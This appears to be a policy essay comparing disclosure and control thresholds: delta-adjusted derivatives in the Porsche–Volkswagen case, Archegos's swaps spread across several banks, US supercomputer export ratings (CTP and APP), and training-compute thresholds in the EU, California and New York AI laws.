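Suppose a company has 100 million voting shares and an investor holds call options on 6 million of them, with a delta of 0.6. The investor has no other position in the company, and the lowest disclosure threshold is 5%.

| Terms of the options | Delta | Shares counted | Share of votes | Disclosure required? |
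|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder can receive shares | 0.6 | 6.0 million | 6.0% | Yes |
| Cash only | 0.6 | 3.6 million | 3.6% | No |
| Cash only, after the share price rises | 0.85 | 5.1 million | 5.1% | Yes |

The full count makes sense for the first contract because the holder can demand all 6 million shares, whatever the delta. For the second, the delta-adjusted number is roughly how many shares the seller needs as a hedge, and so roughly how many the contract has taken off the market.

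The investor cannot reduce either count by selling the company's shares short, because the Directive prohibits netting long and short positions. Netting makes sense for measuring a bank's potential losses, but an investor with a short position can still exercise an option and vote with the shares.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/761* (2015) sets out how to calculate the delta. A contract whose value moves one for one with the share has a delta of 1. For other contracts, the holder must use a generally accepted pricing model that accounts for interest rates, dividends, the time left on the contract, and the share's price and volatility. The holder must keep using the same model and recalculate the count every day from the last closing price.

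This still leaves room for judgement. An investor might hold cash-settled calls on 11% of a company's shares, with the share price at €50, a strike price of €52 and three months to expiry. Assuming no interest or dividends, the Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price options, gives a delta of about 0.43 if annual volatility is 30% and about 0.46 if it is 40%. The holding would count as 4.7% at the lower volatility and 5.1% at the higher, so the investor's estimate of volatility can determine whether it has to disclose at a 5% threshold.

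Delta rises with the share price, so a sudden jump can also push a holding far over the threshold before anyone has disclosed it. Volkswagen's price more than doubled in a single trading day. Because the calculation uses the last closing price, other investors would learn of the position only after such a jump.

### Would the amended rule have revealed Porsche's position?

The amended rule would probably have revealed most of Porsche's position months earlier. Each matched pair of call and put options moved one for one with the share price, so if regulators treated the pair as one contract, its delta would be 1 and the options would count in full. By early March 2008, more than seven months before its announcement, Porsche would then have had to disclose that it had passed 50%. Short sellers could have seen how few shares would be left to buy.

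The result is less clear if regulators look only at the calls. Allen and colleagues estimate that on 17 October Porsche's calls were worth €20.5 billion and its puts would have cost it only €77 million. The share price must therefore have been far above most of the strike prices, so the delta of most calls was close to 1. A week later the calls were worth €8.5 billion and the puts would have cost €3.7 billion. The delta of the calls had fallen, so a count of the calls alone, weighted by delta, would have shrunk just before the squeeze, even if Porsche still held as many of them.

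The amended rule requires the holder of the option, as well as the owner of the shares, to disclose. This matters here because the banks could have stayed below 5% under either version, and only Porsche's disclosure would have shown the size of the whole position. The Commission's regulation also extends an existing exemption to instruments that dealers hold to serve clients or to hedge those trades, to avoid meaningless notifications.

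### Do cash-settled options belong in the count at all?

One can reasonably argue that cash-settled options give their holder no control over a company, because they carry no votes. Porsche could not have told the banks how to vote, and it said in its October announcement that it would buy any Volkswagen shares "in each case at market price", as any other investor would have to. A fund that holds cash-settled options only because it expects the price to rise has no more say in the company than someone who owns no shares. If the threshold is meant to show who holds votes, counting these options overstates the fund's influence.

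However, the holder of a cash-settled option can often get the shares when the option ends. Once the bank no longer owes money on the option, it no longer needs the shares it held as a hedge and has a reason to sell them. The option holder has just received cash that covers any rise in the price, and may be the most willing buyer. Porsche's later purchases support this argument. On 19 December 2008 it exercised calls and bought another 14.2 million voting shares, which raised its stake to 47.37%. On 5 January 2009 it did the same for another 10 million shares and reached a majority of 50.76%.

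Porsche also influenced when the banks' shares came onto the market, even though it did not own them. Its decision to settle some of its options on 29 October eased the shortage. In 2009 it considered selling options to raise money, but redeeming many of them would have led the banks to sell their hedges and push down Volkswagen's share price.

Still, a bank doesn't have to sell the shares it holds as a hedge to the option holder. It might find another buyer, or hedge with derivatives and own no shares, as Maple did after passing its shares to other banks. It is therefore reasonable for a disclosure rule to count cash-settled options but report them separately, without treating them as votes the holder already has. The Directive counts them and requires notifications to distinguish between physical and cash settlement.

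### What this means for leases of compute

An ordinary lease of chips resembles a physically settled contract because the developer gets to use the chips, so a threshold based on control should count them in full. The equivalent of a cash-settled option would be a contract that paid the developer if the rental price of chips rose. A compute threshold should leave such contracts out, because the payment might help the developer afford more computing, but the contract itself doesn't provide any chips for training a model.

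The reply about the hedging bank is weaker for compute. A bank can hold shares as a hedge for years and still have them to sell when the option ends. But a data-centre operator that sold protection against higher rents would lose income by leaving its chips idle, so other customers would probably be using them when the contract ended.

Some contracts could combine the two, for example by letting a supplier pay compensation instead of providing chips. The Directive applies its delta adjustment only when a contract can be settled only in cash. A compute rule should be similarly strict, or companies could avoid the full count by adding a cash alternative that neither side expects to use.

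The Directive also counts a right to receive shares before the holder exercises it. This suits a disclosure rule, because other investors want to know what someone could soon acquire. A compute reporting rule could likewise require developers to disclose the full size of their options on capacity, separately from the chips they control.

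## Archegos, 2021: one position spread across several banks

Porsche bought its Volkswagen options from a single bank, so that bank at least knew how many Porsche held. Archegos Capital Management, a New York firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, spread its contracts across about a dozen banks, and none of them knew the size of the whole position until Archegos ran out of money. By March 2021 it had exposure to more than half the shares of several companies, but it kept its direct holdings below 5% of each company's shares, the level at which US law requires disclosure.

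### How a total return swap works

Archegos mostly used total return swaps. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of the bank's directors commissioned after the collapse, explains them using the example of a client that has $5,000 and wants the gains and losses on $25,000 of a company's shares. The client could borrow $20,000 and buy the shares, or it could enter a swap and deposit the $5,000 with the bank as collateral (initial margin). Under the swap, the client pays the bank interest plus any fall in the shares' value below $25,000, and the bank pays the client any rise above that amount.

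If the shares rise to $28,000, the client gains $3,000 less interest. If they fall to $22,000, it loses $3,000 plus interest.

The bank typically hedges by buying the shares, here $25,000 worth, as soon as it agrees to the swap, as Maple Bank did in the Porsche case. The bank therefore owns the shares even though the client has the exposure to their price.

As the price moves, the losing side has to hand over more collateral, called variation margin. If the shares in the example rise to $30,000, the client can withdraw its $5,000 gain and use it as initial margin for another $25,000 of shares. The original $5,000 deposit then covers only 16.7% of the first position instead of 20%. Credit Suisse exposed itself to this drop in coverage by fixing the initial margin on Archegos's swaps as a dollar amount, usually for two years.

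### How large the position became

The first three rows of this table come from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Archegos, Hwang and three employees. The last row is what Archegos told its banks on the evening of 25 March, according to Credit Suisse.

| Date | Capital | Gross exposure | Exposure per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | $6.40 |
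| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | $7.00 |
| 22 March 2021 | Over $36 billion | Over $160 billion | About $4.40 |
| 25 March 2021 | $9–10 billion | $120 billion | $12–13 |

Archegos looked least indebted just before it failed because its capital had grown, mainly through gains on its own positions. When the prices of those positions fell, the capital disappeared.

The $120 billion gross exposure combines $70 billion of bets on rising prices (long positions) with $50 billion of bets on falling prices (short positions). The short swaps mostly referred to broad funds and baskets of shares, and the CFTC describes them as a hedge against the market risk of the long positions. The net figure of $20 billion is misleading too, because the short positions would have paid out if the whole market had fallen but offered little protection if only a few of the companies Archegos had bet on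 fell.

The SEC alleges that by late March, Archegos's shares and swaps together were equivalent to over 70% of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company, and over 60% of one class of shares in the US broadcaster Discovery. It alleges that the figure was over 50% for both the media company ViacomCBS and the Chinese video service iQIYI, and over 45% for Tencent Music. These percentages rely on Archegos's own estimates of how many shares were available to trade.

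Purchases on this scale pushed up prices, and the SEC accuses Archegos of intending this. In June 2020 an analyst at the firm asked Hwang whether a rise in ViacomCBS's share price was a sign of strength. Hwang replied, "It is a sign of me buying." The shares rose from about $40 in early January 2021 to $100 on 22 March.

That evening, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares, and its share price fell by about 10% the next day. Archegos bought more, mostly through swaps, and used up its cash. On 24 March it lost 48% of its capital and told its banks that it could not meet the $10.7 billion of margin calls it expected the following day. The banks refused to wait while Archegos sold its positions gradually, and by 26 March they were selling the shares themselves.

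Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Its report cites public reporting that Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $1 billion and UBS $774 million. Deutsche Bank, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs reported immaterial losses.

### Ownership reports named the banks

According to the SEC, Archegos generally switched from buying a company's shares to buying swaps as its holding approached 5%. Its chief risk officer, Scott Becker, circulated a daily report to make sure its holdings stayed below that level. The US disclosure rule did not count the swaps, but the EU's rule, as amended after the Porsche case, would have counted them in full.

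The banks had to report large holdings, including the shares they bought as hedges. These reports correctly named the owners of the shares but did not name the investor who would gain or lose from them.

On 18 February 2021, a bank employee asked Archegos's head trader, William Tomita, how much exposure the firm had to GSX through other banks. Tomita answered that Archegos was not a "disclosed holder" of GSX. The employee pointed out that this left out swaps, and that GSX's disclosed holders were mainly banks and other financial institutions, the kind of firms that would hold shares to hedge swaps. The employee worried that Archegos might have exposure to almost 20% of the company.

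The true figure was about 59%. Tomita suggested that other investors' swaps explained the banks' holdings, and the bank let Archegos buy more. Another bank had asked about the same pattern in December and got a similar answer.

### Each bank saw only its own contracts

Even a bank that looked past the ownership reports to its own swaps with Archegos could see only part of the position. In early March, Credit Suisse's largest single-company position with Archegos was worth $3.3 billion, or just over 8% of the company's shares available to trade. On 22 March, the bank valued Archegos's ViacomCBS position at about $5.1 billion, evidently counting only its own contracts. The SEC puts the total across all banks at $28.6 billion.

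This matters because a bank has to estimate how quickly it could sell its hedges if the client failed. If Credit Suisse's part of the ViacomCBS position equaled five days of normal trading in the shares, the whole position equaled 28 days.

Limits at individual banks can miss a large total. In a simplified example, six banks each refuse to give any customer exposure to more than 5% of a company's shares. A customer who reaches the limit at all six has exposure to 30% of the shares.

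| Bank | Shares covered by the customer's swaps | Share of the company | Above the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 million | 4.8% | No |
| B | 4.5 million | 4.5% | No |
| C | 4.2 million | 4.2% | No |
| D | 3.9 million | 3.9% | No |
| E | 3.6 million | 3.6% | No |
| F | 3.0 million | 3.0% | No |
| **All six** | **24.0 million** | **24.0%** | **Yes** |

Limits at each bank can also encourage customers to spread their positions. In November 2020 one bank asked Archegos to move some of its most concentrated positions to other banks, which would have reduced that bank's risk but not the total. When another bank reached its cap on GSX, Hwang persuaded another investment firm to move its GSX position elsewhere, and Archegos used the capacity this freed. Archegos also looked for new banks to trade with.

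Some banks tried to find out Archegos's total position, but they relied on Archegos to tell them. One required it to confirm in writing, for each swap, that its shares and long derivatives together came to less than 5% of the company. This was the right quantity to count, but the SEC alleges that some of the confirmations were false. It also alleges that Archegos told several banks that its largest position was 35% of its capital. In January 2021 the true figure was over 60%.

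Credit Suisse might not have protected itself even if it had known Archegos's total position, because it failed to act on the risks it could see. In 2019 it cut Archegos's standard initial margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Archegos then exceeded the bank's risk limits for much of 2020, a year in which Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from it. In February 2021 one of the bank's analysts warned that Credit Suisse saw only "a vertical slice" of Archegos's portfolio and that all the banks might try to sell at once. The head of the unit did not pass the warning on to senior managers. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank let Archegos withdraw $2.4 billion of variation margin.

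Still, a more cautious bank would have needed to know Archegos's total positions to judge its risk. On 27 March, after the default, the banks discussed sending their positions to an independent lawyer, a regulator or another third party, who would add them up and coordinate the sales. Their lawyers had already agreed that no bank could reveal its Archegos positions to the others on their calls. Several banks declined to take part in a coordinated sale, and Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura reached their own agreement the next day.

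### Rule 10B-1

In December 2021 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made the investor report the total. The commissioners voted three to two along party lines, as the law firm Dechert notes in *SEC Proposes to Require Reporting of Large Security-Based Swap Positions* (2022). The proposal did not directly mention Archegos, but many saw it as a response to the collapse, according to Snow, in *The SEC's Proposed Rule for Reporting Large Security-Based Swap Positions*.

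Proposed Rule 10B-1 covered swaps based on individual securities or loans, or on narrow groups of them. For swaps on shares, an investor would have had to report a position once it reached the lower of two thresholds: a gross notional amount of $300 million, counting both long and short positions (JD Supra), and 5% of the company's outstanding shares (Finadium, *US SEC proposes reporting of equity Total Return Swaps over $300 million*).

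The investor would have had one business day to file, and the report would have been public. The SEC (2022) also wanted the report to include the investor's holdings of the underlying shares and any related instruments. The law firm Skadden notes in *SEC Proposes New Disclosure Rule for Security-Based Swap Positions* (2022) that the investor would not have had to name its banks. The reported total would have been the same even if the investor had split its position among six banks.

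The rule would probably have exposed Archegos well before it failed. On 1 July 2020, almost nine months before the collapse, Archegos already had more than $750 million of exposure to each of six companies that were later among its ten largest positions. These figures include shares as well as swaps, but Archegos held the vast majority of its long exposure through swaps.

The strongest opposition came from investment funds. The Managed Funds Association (MFA), a trade group, argued that public reports would expose its members' trading strategies and other confidential information, and asked the SEC to collect the reports privately instead. It also objected that the rule would require next-day public reporting of some positions with a gross notional amount as low as $150 million. After the SEC reopened the consultation in June 2023 to take comments on a new staff analysis, the MFA hired NERA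 Economic Consulting to review it. NERA concluded that the analysis did not adequately support publicly naming the holders.

The confidentiality objection has some merit. If other traders know that a fund has a large position and may soon have to sell, they can sell first and push the price down. Private reports would avoid this and still let the SEC add up a fund's swaps. But the banks would know no more than they did in 2021 unless the SEC warned them, whereas public reports would have let each bank check what Archegos told it.

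MFA (2024) also argued, citing several recent court decisions, that the proposed rule exceeded the SEC's legal authority, although Congress had authorised the agency in 2010 to require reports of large positions in these swaps.

The SEC withdrew its proposed Rule 10B-1 in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals, in *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025). It said it would have to publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. In June 2023 it had adopted a companion rule against fraud and manipulation in these swaps.

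Since November 2021, US rules have required firms to report individual security-based swap trades to data repositories, which gives regulators another source of information. While drafting Rule 10B-1, the SEC considered having the repositories report or publish positions instead. Such a system could check an investor's own total against trade records, which the banks dealing with Archegos could not do.

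A count of controlled compute likewise works only if someone adds up each customer's contracts across all its providers. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold at every cloud company while controlling several times the threshold in total. The US rule of November 2026 adds up linked data centres, but that would not reveal the total if the sites were unconnected. The developer could report its own total, but a regulator would need the providers' records to check it.

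## Supercomputer export limits, 1990s to 2006: rated speed as the measure

A regulator that knew who controlled every chip would still have to measure how much the chips can do. The usual measure is rated speed, a machine's theoretical maximum speed. From 1991 to 2006, the United States used such a rating to decide which supercomputers needed an export licence. It restricted exports because other countries could use the machines to simulate nuclear explosions or design stealth aircraft. The limits applied to the machine itself, so the problems with them were unrelated to who owned it.

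### Composite theoretical performance

The rating was called composite theoretical performance (CTP) and was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation.

An exporter first worked out how many operations each processor could perform per second. It then multiplied the result by 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96), which is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, and kept the highest figure. Finally, it combined the processors:

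CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the theoretical performance of each processor, taken in order from the fastest, and C is a coefficient that depends on how the processors are connected. If they share memory, C is 75% for every processor after the first. If they have separate memories, C falls in steps, from 75% for the second processor to 30% for any beyond the 256th. Links slower than 20 megabytes a second generally reduce C further.

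Suppose a machine has 300 processors, each rated at 1,000 MTOPS, with separate memories and fast links. Their ratings add up to 300,000 MTOPS, but the machine's CTP is 143,050 MTOPS.

The formula thus partly allowed for the difficulty of getting many processors to work together. But it gave a link of 20 megabytes a second the same credit as one 50 times faster, and exporters did not have to add up the rated speeds of separate computers joined by an ordinary network.

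### Limits that rose almost a thousandfold

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), analysts at the Congressional Research Service, trace the limits in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

| Date | Rating above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
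| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 on are for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit, initially 2,000 MTOPS, until the government abolished the distinction in August 2000.

Officials raised the limits to keep up with the computer market. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The January 2002 limit matched the rating of a popular 32-processor server. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

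Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), objected that the government had not examined how militaries could use the faster computers. The law required the President to address all such potential uses before raising the limit. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers rated at up to 28,000 MTOPS, while the President's report of August 2000 covered 22.

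A computer is still just as useful for designing weapons after shops start selling others that are equally fast. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. But export licences cannot keep a product out of a country when manufacturers sell tens of thousands of units a month around the world. The limit therefore came to reflect what the government could still control, and was a poor guide to which machines were dangerous.

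### Ratings and real work

Two computers with the same CTP could perform very differently. GAO found that the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other parts of the machine. In December 1997, experts from government, industry and universities concluded that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

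CTP overstated the scientific computing capacity of machines with ordinary processors by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It counted operations from instructions that processor makers had added to handle short numbers quickly in multimedia. The Bureau also thought CTP arguably understated the capacity of vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. This suits simulations that repeat the same calculation many times.

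### The clustering objection

A buyer could also keep each machine below the limit and then join the machines into a cluster. By May 1999, people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the government set in August 2000. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers. The necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught students to program clusters. One computing centre in India, which was on a US list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programmes, advertised its own cluster design.

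A limit on single machines did not cover clusters, but adding up the ratings of a cluster's computers would have overstated its performance. Livermore found that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. They also took more labour to run and were unsuitable for problems that could not be divided into parts. GAO warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number in the cluster, because this ignores the time the computers spend distributing tasks and exchanging results.

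The Defense Department generally agreed with GAO about clusters and MTOPS. A Pentagon study quoted in Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) found that by late 1999 the controls "could be easily circumvented". It recommended abandoning them and protecting military software instead.

Like each of Archegos's banks, a company exporting a single computer knew about its own deal but not what the buyer had obtained elsewhere. The problem persists with AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current US chip controls do not by themselves prevent buyers from combining weaker chips or using equivalent computing through the cloud.

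### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with military uses, agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States adopted the new measure in April 2006:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new export limit was 0.75 WT.

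The US government based the weights on the share of peak speed that different machines reached in practice. It chose 0.9 for vector machines after looking at important applications and at Linpack, a standard speed test. The Bureau of Industry and Security called 0.3, the weight for other machines, a "rough approximation" of how they compared with vector machines over a representative range of applications.

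Two machines from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) show the effect. NEC's SX-8 used vector processors, while Cray's XT3 used ordinary AMD Opteron chips. The sizes below are chosen to make their rated speeds equal.

| | NEC SX-8 | Cray XT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 104 | 320 |
| Peak speed of each, in trillions of operations per second | 0.016 | 0.0052 |
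| Rated speed of the machine | 1.664 | 1.664 |
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Adjusted peak performance | 1.50 WT | 0.50 WT |
| Above the limit of 0.75 WT? | Yes | No |

A machine without vector processors needed a licence above 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine needed one above about 0.83 trillion. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) also counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, so operations on shorter numbers could no longer inflate a machine's rating.

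### What the weights left out

The guide describes APP as a "not to exceed" value, a ceiling on performance that does not account for how fast data moves in and out. Two machines with the same processors therefore had the same APP even if one had slower memory. Actual speed also depended on software, since good tuning could in some cases double an application's speed.

The formula had no weight for network speed either. Exporters had to count all the processors if a specially designed network joined them, but only those in the fastest single computer, or node, if the network was a standard one such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's examples, a Cray XT3 with 4,096 Opteron processors had an APP of 6.39 WT, while an Ethernet cluster of four-processor nodes had an APP of 0.00624 WT, however many nodes it contained. With 1,024 nodes, the cluster would have had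 as many processors as the XT3, running at the same speed, but about a thousandth of the APP.

That greatly understated the cluster's performance. If the cluster did a third as much work as the XT3, the ratio Livermore gave in 2000 as the best case for clusters, a rating proportionate to its work would be 2.1 WT, almost three times the limit.

Officials knew about clusters when they made this choice, and they set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The Defense Department said that controls could limit access to the most efficient and reliable machines but could not stop military computing altogether. If buyers could assemble clusters from parts on sale everywhere, giving clusters a higher rating would not have stopped them from getting those parts.

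A simple formula was also practical because exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications, without running tests. The government had considered measures that included memory or network speed, but these were hard to define or required manufacturers to reveal more confidential data. Another proposal, counting processors, would have been easier, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was.

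Under CTP, an exporter could sell a computer with one processor and three empty slots, which the buyer could fill later. GAO described a proposal to rate such a machine as if all four slots were full, which resembles counting options on capacity. Critics replied that buyers could still form clusters or install faster chips. The proposal was rejected, and APP continued to rate computers as shipped. Even if the customer could pay the manufacturer to unlock more speed, the extra speed did not count until the manufacturer unlocked it.

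Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed since 2002 would no longer need a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). GAO could not find out why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over other limits, because they had not documented their reasoning. The Defense Department answered that many of the 29 computers were obsolete or soon would be, and that small mass-produced servers would soon have passed the old limit.

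The limits kept rising after the formula changed. The government told Congress of a higher APP limit in February 2011 (Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*) and of another in June 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*).

### How the weights compare with delta

The weights of 0.9 and 0.3 are an early counterpart of delta. They convert a computer's rated speed into an estimate of its speed on real work, much as delta scales down an option's notional amount. After the adjustment, two computers with the same rated speed, or two option positions with the same notional amount, can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

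Unlike delta, APP's two weights were fixed, like the factors the Basel Committee sets for banks. This left exporters little to argue about, but it created a sharp boundary between vector processors and other chips. To count as a vector processor, a chip needed at least eight vector registers (small stores that each hold a list of numbers), each with room for at least 64 numbers. A chip of the same speed that narrowly missed this definition counted for a third as much.

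A sharp boundary also encourages manufacturers to design products that fall just below it. The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were based on the speed of a chip's connections as well as its total processing performance. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the restricted chips, but with slower connections. A weight that fell gradually as connection speed fell would have given Nvidia less to gain from this change.

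AI thresholds based on rated performance can also overstate or understate what a developer can do, whether it rents or owns its chips. If a developer uses two poorly connected clusters, adding their full ratings together may give too high a figure, while counting only the larger cluster may give too low a figure, especially for work that divides easily between sites.

The right weights also depend on what the government wants to limit. APP rated any processor that could not handle 64-bit numbers at zero, because officials were concerned about scientific and military simulations. AI developers do much of their work with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so a chip built only for that work could have trained AI models without counting towards the limit.

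## Training-run thresholds: counting the operations used

The supercomputer limits were based on a machine's maximum performance. AI laws in the EU, California and New York are based instead on the number of operations used to train a particular model. This largely avoids the question of who owns the hardware.

### The EU threshold: 10²⁵ FLOP

Once a model passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, but must supply the evidence. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,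 whichever is higher.

The Act counts "cumulative" computation. The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that developers should generally count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a large body of data, and the fine-tuning that follows. It also includes generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model, unless the data are publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the operations used to generate all 100.

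Developers may leave out safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs.

### The California and New York threshold: 10²⁶ operations

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations to do so (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.

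The law requires every frontier developer to publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

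New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version also required a model's computing to have cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. It defined large developers by compute, but lawmakers replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The 10²⁶ threshold and the list of what counts as training also match California's in the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

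The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to how much compute a company uses. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could train the world's largest model and still be in the lighter tier.

### Rented and owned chips count alike

None of these laws bases the count on who owns the chips. The California and New York definitions refer to the person who trains the model. The Commission's guidelines refer to the number of chips "used or expected to be used", and treat later work on a model as the provider's own if someone else does it on the provider's behalf.

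An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied the same principle to cost. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing. A company training on its own chips would have had to price the run as if it had rented them.

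The EU's count can include work on chips that the developer neither owns nor controls. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company apparently has to count the operations that produced the data, but it may have no way of measuring them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service.

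Ownership still matters for some of the duties a threshold triggers. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to secure the physical infrastructure as well as the model, and a developer that rents its hardware needs the owner's help to do that.

### From chips to operations

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for converting capacity into use:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × rated speed × utilisation

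Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps in the calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

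20,000 × 7,776,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run passes the EU's threshold after about 15 days. It would take 146 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the developer has no duties under the California or New York law unless it intends to train the model for that long.

Utilisation can change the result by a factor of three. At 20%, the same chips would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and at 60% they would perform 9.2 × 10²⁵. To reach 10²⁶ in that time, a developer would need about 65,000 H100s at 20% utilisation and 22,000 at 60%. A regulator who knows only how many chips a developer has can therefore only roughly estimate the largest model it could train.

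Using shorter numbers can also raise a run's operation count. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whether it uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H100 is rated twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the same run at the same utilisation would come to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to pass the American thresholds. The chips' total processing performance, which adjusts for bit length, would be unchanged. Counting operations equally is probably better for judging a model's abilities. Erben and colleagues report that, for a given number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

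A regulator can check the result without looking at the chips at all. Training most large language models takes about six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need:

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This agrees with the estimate from the chips. The two methods can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of false reporting only if it exceeded a factor of ten. The Commission lets developers choose their method as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

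### Executive Order 14110: a threshold of each kind

Executive Order 14110, which the US issued in October 2023 and has since revoked, counted both use and capacity. Its training threshold of 10²⁶ operations covered models that developers had trained or planned to train. The order also required reports on the existence and location of any single-site computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

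Companies had to report such a cluster if they acquired, developed or possessed it, regardless of who used it. A cloud company would have had to report a cluster even if it rented every chip to one developer, while the developer would have reported only the training run. But possession is broader than ownership, so a tenant that took over a whole data centre might have had to report the cluster too.

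| Threshold | What it counts | Who has the duty | Do 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Operations used to train a model | The model's provider | Yes, after 15 days |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ operations | Operations used to train a model | The developer | No |
| Executive Order 14110: 10²⁶ operations (revoked) | Operations used to train a model | The developer | No |
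| Executive Order 14110: 10²⁰ FLOP/s (revoked) | Rated speed of a cluster at one site | The company that acquires, develops or possesses the cluster | No: their rated speed is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

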